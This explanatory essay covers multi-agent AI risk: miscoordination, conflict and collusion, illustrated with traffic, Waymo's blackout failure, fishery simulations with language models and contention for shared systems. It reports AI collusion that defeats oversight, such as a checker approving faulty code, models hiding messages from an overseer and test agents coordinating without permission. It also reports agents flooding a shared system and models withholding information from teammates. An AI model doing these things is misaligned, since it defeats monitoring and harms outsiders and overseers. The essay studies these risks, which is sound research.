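# When AI Agents' Failure to Coordinate Is the Danger, and When Their Success Is

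## Coordination and the three ways it goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, usually on someone's behalf. Agents increasingly share their environment with other agents, such as when they edit the same software, trade in the same market or drive on the same road. Each agent's best action then depends on what the others do, and the agents may come from different companies and have no history together. Research on these situations draws on game theory, economics and machine learning, and much of it is called cooperative AI. Most of this research aims to make agents better at working together, but that ability does harm in some settings, which depend on agents not working together.

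An AI assistant that is asked to book a restaurant table for Friday, and that searches, books, and books again if the restaurant cancels, is an agent. The diner is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Staff at the booking site who watch for abuse and can freeze an account are overseers, and an AI system can also do that job. A family that finds every table taken is an outsider, because the agents' actions affect them but they are not in the group. Agents coordinate when they fit their actions to one another's. For example, two friends' assistants might settle on the same restaurant at the same hour, either by exchanging messages or by each guessing what the other will pick. The term covers both good and bad results.

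### Two questions, three failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the possible failures by two features of a setting. The first is whether we want the agents to cooperate or compete. Robots in one warehouse should cooperate, while sellers in a market should compete. The second is whether the agents' goals are identical, partly overlapping, or completely opposed, meaning that whatever one agent gains another loses.

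| | Identical goals | Overlapping goals | Opposed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation wanted | Miscoordination | Conflict | (empty) |
| Competition wanted | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion by some agents against the rest |

Miscoordination, the simplest of these, occurs when agents all want the same outcome and still miss it. It is measured by how far they fall short of the best result they could have reached together. The agents' goals must be identical, as they are for two agents on a team that wins or loses as a whole. Two agents that want the same prize don't qualify if only one can win it. People rarely meet this condition, because even teammates care who scores, but AI agents meet it easily, since one principal can give many of them the same goal. Miscoordination often arises over conventions, where several rules would work equally well but only if everyone follows the same one.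 For example, all cars can drive on the left or all on the right, but a mixture fails, as a driving experiment with two language models showed.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than people ordinarily do. They mean any outcome, among agents whose goals partly overlap, that leaves somebody worse off than necessary without making anybody better off. Economists would say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. Wars and lawsuits usually fit this definition, and so does a depleted fishery. Hammond and colleagues also give a low-stakes example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let the diner choose later, and cancel the rest. If every diner's assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but have empty tables.

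The empty cell follows from that definition. When one agent's gain is always another's equal loss, no change can help one without hurting another, so the agents cannot miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. For example, however two people split a fixed sum of money, none of it is wasted. In an earlier talk of the same title, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond (2023) added that cooperation makes little sense for such a population as a whole, but smaller groups inside it can still cooperate. Two poker players can signal their cards to each other to take a third player's money. That cooperation is unwanted, so it belongs in the bottom row.

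### One game with two outsiders

A small game shows why the agents themselves would find it hard to tell the top row from the bottom row. Two agents each choose Tuesday or Thursday without talking. If they choose the same day, each earns 3; otherwise each earns 0. A third party makes no choice but gains or loses when the agents match.

Suppose the agents are assistants for two friends who want to eat together, and the restaurant gains 2 from the booking. Now suppose they instead set prices for the only two shops in a village and are choosing a day to raise them. If both shops raise prices on the same day, customers have nowhere else to go and lose a total of 8. If only one does, its customers go to the other shop and the price rise fails.

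| | Each agent | Restaurant | Total, dinner | Customers | Total, price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 3 | 2 | 8 | −8 | −2 |
| Different days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent needs only its own column to work out its best choice. If it thinks the other agent will pick Tuesday with probability *q*, then Tuesday earns it 3*q* on average and Thursday earns it 3(1 − *q*), so it should pick Tuesday whenever *q* is above one half. The calculation doesn't include the outsider's payoff. Because the agents' own payoffs are the same in both versions, the agents cannot use them to work out which version they are in. Practice would not help either, because a training method that rewards each agent with its own earnings uses the same numbers in both games, so there is no reason for it to produce different behaviour.

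The value of being good at the game does differ. If *p* is the chance that the agents match and *e* is the outsider's payoff when they do, the average total is *p* × (6 + *e*). Agents that toss coins match half the time, which gives an average of 4 for the dinner and −1 for the price rise. For agents that always match, the averages are 8 and −2. The same improvement in skill therefore doubles both the benefit of the dinner and the damage from the price rise.

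The formula changes sign at *e* = −6. When *e* is between −6 and 0, a match adds to the total but harms an outsider who had no say. For example, if the outsider loses 4, the total is still 2. Someone has to decide whether the agents' gains can justify the outsider's loss, because that can't be calculated.

Making the agents care about everybody would fix only part of this. If both agents aim for the best total, the dinner game stays much the same. In the price game, they now want to choose different days, but that also takes coordination, and agents that choose by coin toss would still pick the same day half the time. (A real shop has the easier option of leaving its prices alone.) The agents also can't weigh the loss of 8 until they learn of it from somewhere other than their own earnings.

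People who can see the outsider's loss do not reliably avoid causing it either. Bland and Nikiforakis (2015), in *Coordination with third-party externalities*, ran a laboratory game close to this one. Bradley (2015), in *Communication and Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*, sets out its payoffs. Two players each pick High or Low. A match on High pays them 7 each, a match on Low pays them 5 each and a passive third person 4, and a mismatch pays nobody anything. The experimenters varied what the third person got when both picked High. Large harms changed some players' choices. But when the players' own earnings favoured the harmful choice, many appeared to ignore even a large loss to the third person, including people who had shown concern for others when choosing how to divide money. One possible reason, judging from the payoffs, is that a player willing to give up 2 to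 spare the third person earns nothing by picking Low if the partner picks High. Doubts about the partner can therefore push considerate people towards the harmful match.

Paying people only when their answers match can also lead them to lie. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes a design by Weisel and Shalvi in which two players roll dice in private and report the results in turn, earning money only if the reports agree. The second player can copy the first player's number and secure payment for both at the expense of an outsider, the experiment's funder. The paper notes that reports strayed much further from what fair dice would produce than when people played only for themselves, though a later replication found a smaller effect.

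### What counts as collusion

Most people would say that the two shops are colluding, but it is harder to say why, because "collusion" has no agreed definition, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. They write that it usually means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, often in breach of a law or rule. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires that the agents collaborate both secretly and against the rules or aims of whoever designed the system. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) write in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that collusion is usually defined as a coordinated departure from rules or norms to gain an advantage over others, and they don't mention secrecy. Foxabbott and colleagues, in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), require only that the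 agents act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense.

These definitions give different answers in the price game. If the shops match prices openly and no rule forbids it, they collude by Foxabbott's test but not by any of the stricter ones. Foxabbott's test would also cover the version in which the outsider loses 4 and the total rises. A definition that requires a broken rule is easier to apply, but it misses any conduct that lawmakers have not yet thought of. Hammond and colleagues point out that existing law may not cover some forms of AI collusion.

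Their own definition of collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This broad definition doesn't require secrecy or intent, which are hard to attribute to a simple trading program, and it doesn't require rivalry either. Economists mostly study collusion among competitors who would each do better by undercutting the others, but AI agents can collude even when they have exactly the same goal. A company might have one agent write software and a second one check it, both with the goal of getting the product out on time. If the checker approves faulty code, the check is worthless, even though the agents were never competing. Several methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system testing or supervising another. It therefore makes sense to count as collusion any coordination between AI agents that were supposed to compete or act independently, usually in a way that harms an outsider.

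Because the definition is so broad, someone has to decide which cooperation is unwanted. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem. Agents with the same training data may act alike without coordinating, and a monitor strict enough to catch every cartel would also penalize useful teamwork.

### What better models change

Hammond and colleagues expect the three failures to develop differently as AI improves. Miscoordination should tend to fade, because the only obstacles are poor communication and poor reasoning about one another. If all the agents want the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a motive to lie or deviate. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome that people want, and a more capable agent is better at pursuing its goals.

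*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) provides the best support for the first half. Sun, Wang and colleagues split 32 puzzles between two copies of a model so that neither copy had enough information to solve them alone, let the copies talk, and compared the result with one copy that held the whole puzzle. Across eleven models, the loss from working in pairs shrank steadily as capability rose. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success, and the strongest still lost some. Much of the trouble was in the conversation, where agents made up facts that neither half contained, failed to ask for what they lacked, or accepted their partner's answer without working it out themselves. Instructions aimed at those faults recovered a substantial part of the loss.

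Results are less encouraging when agents can't talk to each other. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models in a game where one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and her partner, Bob, has to name it. The pair gains 10 for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a lamp for free, but the players have never agreed on what the lamp means. She can also give up 5 to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal. Between strangers, Bob has to guess what the lamp means, so using it yields 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Gemini 3 Pro still chose the lamp and used "light on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one.

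Newer models did not reliably do better. When playing Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about three quarters of trials, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at most 11%. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5, which went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, but two small open models found the safe play despite being far from the frontier. When every agent's instructions included a short rule against relying on arbitrary conventions, the agents in the main trials consistently made the safe choice. This fits the logic of the game, because agents can't work out what the lamp means if nobody has decided it. A clever agent can at most notice this, and a rule given to everyone beforehand achieves the same result with less reasoning.

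Copies of one model may find it easier to coordinate, since each can try to predict the others' choices from its own. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies playing without messages often beat the standard game-theoretic baseline in two-player games, especially when success meant choosing the same action. Model size did not predict success, and results were much worse in larger teams. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did worse in the lamp game when told that its partner was a copy. It almost completely stopped removing the wall, apparently because it relied on a convention that the copies did not share.

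*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) raises a different objection. Ten copies of a model needed information from one another to finish tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending it, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible output, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the experimenters automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 rose to 95%, so it knew how to do the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15% because it withheld information.

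Eight models from 2025 are too few to establish a trend, and stronger ones have since replaced them. But some of the eight played Yadav and colleagues' game as if they were rivals, even though their goals were identical on paper. The forecast that miscoordination should fade assumes that agents have the same goal, and a shared instruction does not guarantee that.

The evidence for the second half of the forecast is thinner. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Motwani and others in which language models tried to pass hidden messages while an overseer monitored them. GPT-2 could not do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time. These results show that the ability to collude is growing, but not that models are becoming more inclined to do it. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make collective outcomes worse when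 resources are scarce. The argument from incentives seems stronger to me than either result, but it still supports little more than saying that the forecast may be right.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) are more hopeful. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, they hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on balance, because the gains directly help those who cooperate, while the harm to people left out is secondary. In the small game, this assumes that outsiders seldom lose more than 6. That could well be right on average and still not help the customers of the two shops.

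### Three questions for each case

Since we can't tell from the agents' payoffs which game they are in, we have to look at the setting. Three useful questions in any case are who is harmed, whether the arrangement depends on the agents being independent, and whether the people in charge allowed the coordination.

The first thing to check is who is harmed, because this is often the easiest to trace. When two friends' assistants book different restaurants, the friends themselves are harmed. When sellers' agents coordinate to keep prices high, the harm falls on buyers, who had no part in the arrangement. But harm to outsiders can't be the whole test, because the staff of a well-run bakery also coordinate, and they take customers from the bakery next door.

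It helps to ask what would be lost if all the agents acted as one. Nothing would be lost on a road, where traffic would flow better. Exam marks, though, would become useless to a teacher, who can learn from them only if the students worked separately. Dafoe and colleagues list students passing each other exam answers alongside firms that agree on prices and peer reviewers who sell favourable reviews. Exams, markets and peer review produce useful marks, fair prices and honest judgements only while the parties decide independently.

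Permission to coordinate has to come from whoever sets the rules for the whole setting, such as a competition authority, an examiner or the engineers running a test. An agent's principal is often the wrong person to ask, since a shop owner may be delighted with a pricing agent that has stopped competing. The roughly 1,200 isolated test agents that found one another in 2026 did not have permission. Of the three questions, this is the one an agent can most often answer for itself, because it can read an instruction even when it cannot measure how much outsiders lose. But many settings have no such instruction. If the booking assistants of two rival companies began swapping tables, they would probably find no rule that forbids or allows it.

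## Road traffic

Roads are the clearest case where people want agents to coordinate. Nobody gains from a collision, and predictable traffic benefits drivers, passengers and pedestrians. The usual danger is that cars drive well individually but fail to coordinate with each other.

### Which way to pull over

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated such a failure with a simulated ambulance. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on examples, teaching one the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The ambulance approached the two cars from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in words, and each driving model answered with a simple action, such as moving to the right lane. The experimenters counted a run as a failure if the two cars' moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

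The tuned models failed in 31 of 40 runs. Ordinary GPT-3.5 models, without the extra training, failed in 2 of 40.

Each tuned model had learned a good rule. Two US cars would both move right and leave the left lane clear, and two Indian cars would do the reverse, but a US car and an Indian car together would occupy both lanes. Testing either car on its own would not reveal the problem. Better driving would not fix it either, because neither rule is better and the cars have no time to agree on one. Someone has to set the convention in advance, as the law does on real roads.

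The models are old. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and much stronger models have replaced it. The experimenters also created the clash by putting two countries' rules on one road, so the result doesn't estimate how often real cars would block an ambulance. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and note that it leaves out complex sensors and continuous steering. A current model that knows which country it is in would presumably follow the right rule. The risk is greater where no law says what to do, such as when two cars meet in a narrow street and one must reverse.

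### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Drivers can agree on every rule and still all end up worse off than necessary. The best-known example is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts on a narrow road and ends on a motorway, and the southern route starts on a motorway and ends on a narrow road. Each motorway always takes 45 minutes, and each narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. If the drivers split evenly, each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so everyone's journey takes 65 minutes.

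The city now opens a free shortcut from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second, which takes no time to cross. Drivers can use both narrow roads and avoid the motorways. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a motorway, so each driver does best to take both narrow roads, whatever the others do. When everyone does this, the journey takes 80 minutes. A driver who switches back to an old route alone takes 85 minutes, with 40 on the narrow road and 45 on the motorway.

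In Hammond and colleagues' terms this is conflict, because each driver wants a short journey for themselves. Talking would not solve it, because if the others all promised to avoid the shortcut, a driver who broke the promise would get across in about 40 minutes.

A coordinator who could direct all the cars would save everyone 15 minutes by closing the shortcut. The coordinator could do very slightly better by keeping it open for 500 drivers and splitting the other 3,500 evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road would then carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes.

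| | Old routes | Shortcut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut closed | 65 min | – | 65 min |
| Shortcut open, each driver chooses selfishly | 85 min (nobody uses them) | 80 min | 80 min |
| Shortcut open to 500 drivers | 67.5 min | 45 min | 64.7 min |

The last plan has the lowest average travel time, but on any morning seven drivers in eight have a longer trip than they would with the shortcut closed. The coordinator could rotate access, so that each driver gets the shortcut one day in eight and everyone gains over time. A less scrupulous coordinator could give it to the same 500 people every day.

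Drivers who cared about everyone's time could reach the same result without a coordinator. When a narrow road carries 2,250 cars, one more car spends 22.5 minutes on it and adds about 22.5 minutes in total to the other drivers' journeys. Together these make 45 minutes, the same as the motorway, so drivers who counted both would stop switching to the shortcut once 500 of them were using it. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) proves something similar for automated cars that share roads with self-interested human drivers. If every automated car already minimizes everyone's total travel time, putting them all under one controller leads to no better equilibrium (a settled pattern in which nobody would change route). The proof assumes that delays grow at least as fast as traffic does, and it doesn't cover how the cars reach the equilibrium.

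### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless cars have already failed as a group on real streets. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's driverless taxis drove in the affected area. A month later, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If a car is unsure, it asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

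Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the power cut, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. One car waiting for advice is a minor nuisance, but when hundreds may ask at the same time, each request lengthens the wait for the others, and the waiting cars block the road.

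This comes close to miscoordination, since the cars had one owner and no reason to compete, but no way to take account of one another. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. To clear that kind of jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which Smith suggests is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

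The harm the cars did is hard to measure. Waymo logged 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and apparently needed outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The total probably overstates the problem at dark junctions, because it includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. This count probably understates the problem, because staff were too busy to record everything. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension did not quickly clear the streets.

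Some of the incidents were serious. Firefighters sent to the burning substation that had caused the power cut had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but Waymos were clearly the obstruction at the substation and in the ambulance delay.

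Waymo's remedies are forms of coordination, though they don't require the cars to talk to each other. The company can now mark an area as blacked out for the whole fleet, so cars there ask for help less often. Staff get an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At a March 2026 hearing, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised and agreed with city officials that first responders were having to move too many of its stalled cars. It also acknowledged the officials' position that this was not the city's job. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the supervisors were not convinced the promised changes were enough. The city has asked the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later barred Waymo from freeways, but CBS News'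 *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) attributes the ban to a different problem, Waymo cars driving through construction zones.

### Smoothing a jam with one car

Automated cars can also improve traffic for people who don't use them. On a busy road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it passes backwards, until cars stop with no obstacle ahead. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern and colleagues (2018) reproduced this with more than 20 cars on a circular track in Arizona. Waves formed even though the track had no junctions and nobody changed lanes.

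The experimenters then let a computer control the speed of one car. The car drove at a steady pace and left a large enough gap to absorb the braking ahead. The waves faded, drivers braked hard less often, and the cars together used up to about 40% less fuel. The human drivers did not need to cooperate or even know what the automated car was doing.

A single-lane ring makes the method look better than it would in ordinary traffic, because other drivers can't cut into the gap. In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES tried it on an open road, with 100 specially equipped cars in the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The benefit is harder to measure there, because researchers can't rerun the same morning without the cars.

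### Fleets that gain at other drivers' expense

A few cars can be used to speed up everyone's journey or to slow other people down. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman et al., 2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who choose each day between a short road that jams easily and a longer, wider one. Once the drivers had settled into a pattern, the researchers replaced some of them with a fleet whose operator chose every car's route only to minimize the fleet's own total travel time.

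A small fleet sent all its cars down the short road. They arrived sooner than the drivers they had replaced, and the remaining human drivers took longer than before. Once the fleet made up about a quarter of the traffic, its own cars were causing much of the congestion on the short road, so the operator sent some of them the long way round. Human drivers then saved even more time than the fleet did.

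Under the simulation's formulas, if all 1,000 drivers took whichever road was quicker, both journeys would take about 16.4 minutes. An operator in charge of every car would send about 600 down the short road, where they would take 12.2 minutes, and 400 down the long one, where they would take 18.75. This lowers the average to 14.8 minutes, but only because 400 people take a slower trip. The operator of a small fleet can leave the slower trips to other drivers. The model simplifies the operator's task by assuming it knows exactly how many people will choose each road before it sends out any cars.

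Cars that learn their routes can do similar harm, even without an operator. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the small Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced 377 of them with automated cars. Each car learned by trial and error from its own trips, without communicating with the others. The researchers varied what the cars were rewarded for. The table shows the change in travel times, where a minus sign means a shorter trip.

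| What the reward favoured | Automated cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short trip for the car itself | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Short trips for itself and other automated cars | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| A short average trip for everyone | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Long trips for human drivers | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first two rows are almost the same. Cars that chose routes to benefit their own group did no more harm than cars that chose routes to benefit only themselves. In both cases they crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The harm in this simulation therefore came from choosing routes well while ignoring the effect on human drivers, not from teamwork. Total travel time fell, so someone has to judge whether the gain to the automated cars justifies the loss to the human drivers.

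The third row is surprising, because cars that minimize everyone's travel time ought to improve traffic. These cars seem not to have learned how, likely because one car's choice of route barely changes the town's average travel time and so gives the car almost no useful feedback.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, gave each car clearer feedback by rerunning each simulated day without that car and measuring how much sooner everyone else would have arrived. In a model of the German city of Ingolstadt, where 40% of the 1,035 vehicles were automated, automated cars that considered only their own travel time lengthened human drivers' trips by 1.7%, or about 30 seconds on a half-hour trip. Giving a small weight to the delay that each car caused others reduced the increase to 1.1%. A larger weight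 helped human drivers a little more but made traffic as a whole slower.

Psarou and colleagues also report that considerate cars arrived sooner than selfish ones, but the gain was only 0.05 percentage points, and results varied by about 0.7 points between runs. Another test suggests that owners would have little reason to choose considerate cars. When only the most influential tenth of the automated cars had the considerate reward, those cars' trips became 0.2% longer than before automation, while the selfish automated cars' trips became 4.2% shorter.

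A company may also want other drivers' trips to go badly, because those drivers are potential customers. In the two-road simulation, when people could switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet, the operators that deliberately slowed other drivers usually ended up with the most members. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) shows mathematically how this could arise even if the operator only wants more customers. The operator can vary which road it fills from day to day. Its own members get a good average travel time, because it decides who takes the congested road and how often. Independent drivers don't know which road will be jammed, so they have to leave early every day or risk being late. This strategy needs coordination, because cars that chose their roads separately could not plan a jam. The result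 is theoretical, applies to parallel roads between two points, and assumes that people can join or leave the fleet instantly and effortlessly.

The helpful coordinator in Braess's example counted the time of all 4,000 drivers, while a selfish fleet operator counts only its own cars. Space on the fast road is limited, so the operator can save its passengers time by pushing other people onto the slow road. Making some people take the slow road would be easier to defend if everyone took turns, but the operator has no reason to take turns with people outside its fleet.

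Ride-hail drivers have done something similar with fares. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two shortly before flights landed. The apps registered a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers then logged back in to collect it. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder et al., 2020) analysed the tactic as a game and found fare patterns consistent with it in other cities.

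This is a clearer case of collusion than the routing fleets, because the fare is supposed to rise when drivers are scarce, and it reflects scarcity only if drivers decide separately whether to work. At the airport, plenty of drivers were sitting in their cars with their phones off. They told WJLA that the companies paid them too little, which may well have been true, but arriving passengers paid the higher fares.

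## Fisheries, queues and other shared resources

Selfish drivers waste one another's time but don't destroy the road, whereas people who share a fishery can destroy it by overfishing. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". Whoever takes more from a shared resource keeps the whole gain, while everyone who uses it bears the loss.

Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and double back to 100, so the agents can keep catching that amount indefinitely. If each catches 12, 40 remain and grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 tonnes, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake.

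| Monthly catch per agent | Fish at the start of months 1 to 4 | Total per agent after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tonnes | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 96 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120 tonnes |
| 11 tonnes | 100, 90, 70, 30 (then empty) | 39 tonnes |
| 12 tonnes | 100, 80, 40, 0 | 32 tonnes |
| 20 tonnes | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 20 tonnes |

If all five agents take 12 tonnes a month instead of 10, each catches 88 tonnes less over the year. They are tempted to take more because they share the lake. When the lake isn't full, a tonne left in the water becomes two tonnes the next month. If the five agents split those two tonnes equally, the agent that left the tonne gives up 1 tonne and gets back 0.4, while the other four get 1.6 between them without giving up anything. A sole owner would get both tonnes and so would have a reason to wait.

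An agent's best choice also depends on what it expects from the others. If four agents reliably take 10 tonnes a month and the fifth takes 12, the lake runs out of fish in month five, and the fifth agent ends the year with at most 60 tonnes instead of the 120 it would have caught by also taking 10 a month. So even a selfish agent should hold back if it trusts the others to do the same and has enough months left. If it expects them to empty the lake this month, it should take as much as it can.

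### Language models on the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts language models in charge of this lake. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model privately choose their catches each month, see what everyone took, and then talk. The fish can't recover once the stock falls below 5 tonnes, and a run succeeds if they last 12 months. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

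Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource from collapsing in 8 of 15 runs (53%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. With small models such as Llama-3-8B, the resource never lasted past the first month.

Talking helped the agents limit overuse, which rose by about 22% when the four best models could not hold discussions. More than half of what the agents said to each other was negotiation, and they usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Models that had to pick a catch in isolation chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

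Telling each agent that there would be less next month if everyone took more than a certain amount also lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present this one-sentence addition as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also included the sustainable catch, already worked out, so some of the gain may have come from sparing the models a calculation they often got wrong.

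The researchers mainly attribute the failures to poor foresight. Models that did better on separate tests of reasoning about the lake also kept its fish population alive longer. A greedy agent can also make failure more likely. When the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle down, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, though, the group persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches.

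### Newer models

All of those models are now obsolete. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a modified version of the fishery with eight later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 29 of 40 runs (72.5%). When the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, it did so in 85% of runs.

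The improvement on GPT-4o's 53% is smaller than it looks. GPT-4o's figure covers three scenarios, and models did best on the fishery, the only one that Rehm used. The rules also differ. Each of Rehm's agents needs seven units of fish a round and drops out if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. None of the eight models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how those would do.

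The same models did much worse when fish were scarce. In one version, the lake shrinks until it can yield only 28 units a round, while five agents need 35. The lake lasted 12 rounds in 20% of runs without laws and 25% with them. The agents understood that having fewer agents would save the fishery, and they often proposed expelling someone. But across all versions of the game, they passed only 1.6% of the laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled. In a controlled test, voters approved an expulsion law 8% of the time when the preview named who would go, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody.

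The group can save this lake by agreement only if it sacrifices one of its members, so its reluctance is hard to call a failure. But when groups started with a shared reserve of 100 units of money, 10 of 40 fed all five members to the end.

Even a recent model can do badly on the ordinary lake when the agents can't communicate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model fish in silence. With ordinary reasoning, the fish lasted less than six months on average. When the agents were told to work out whether the resource was shared and then to divide it, the fish lasted almost the full 12 months. Prompts to predict the other agents' behavior gave mixed results, and one of them cut survival to three and a half months. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

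That kind of panic can ruin a resource that selfish agents would have preserved. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), language models overdrew a shared energy reserve, even though players who each pursued their own long-term interests would have sustained it under the standard settings.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small commercial models to write strategies for sharing a resource, some for a selfish user and some for a public-spirited one. Simulated users then tended to copy whichever model and attitude had earned more. On a scale where 0% is the worst possible outcome and 100% is the best, groups of four ended up at 91% and groups of 64 at 15%.

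One likely reason is that a group of four sometimes contains only cooperators, while a group of 64 almost never does. Agents in an all-cooperator group earn more than everyone else, so others imitate them. An agent in a large group also gains little by leaving fish in the lake. With 64 agents, one that leaves a tonne gets back about 0.03 tonnes the next month.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

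The resources that AI agents share are more likely to be computer systems than fisheries. Willis and colleagues give the example of an online service that slows down for everyone when too many assistants use it at once. They also note that AI crawlers racing to collect training data have already taken some small code-hosting sites offline.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

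Each agent can benefit individually from sending requests more often. Suppose five agents each send one request a second, and the system picks a request at random whenever it has room. Each agent gets a fifth of the places. If one agent sends 30 requests a second instead, its share rises to 30 in 34, or 88%. Once the others do the same, each agent is back to a fifth, and the system has to handle 150 requests a second instead of five.

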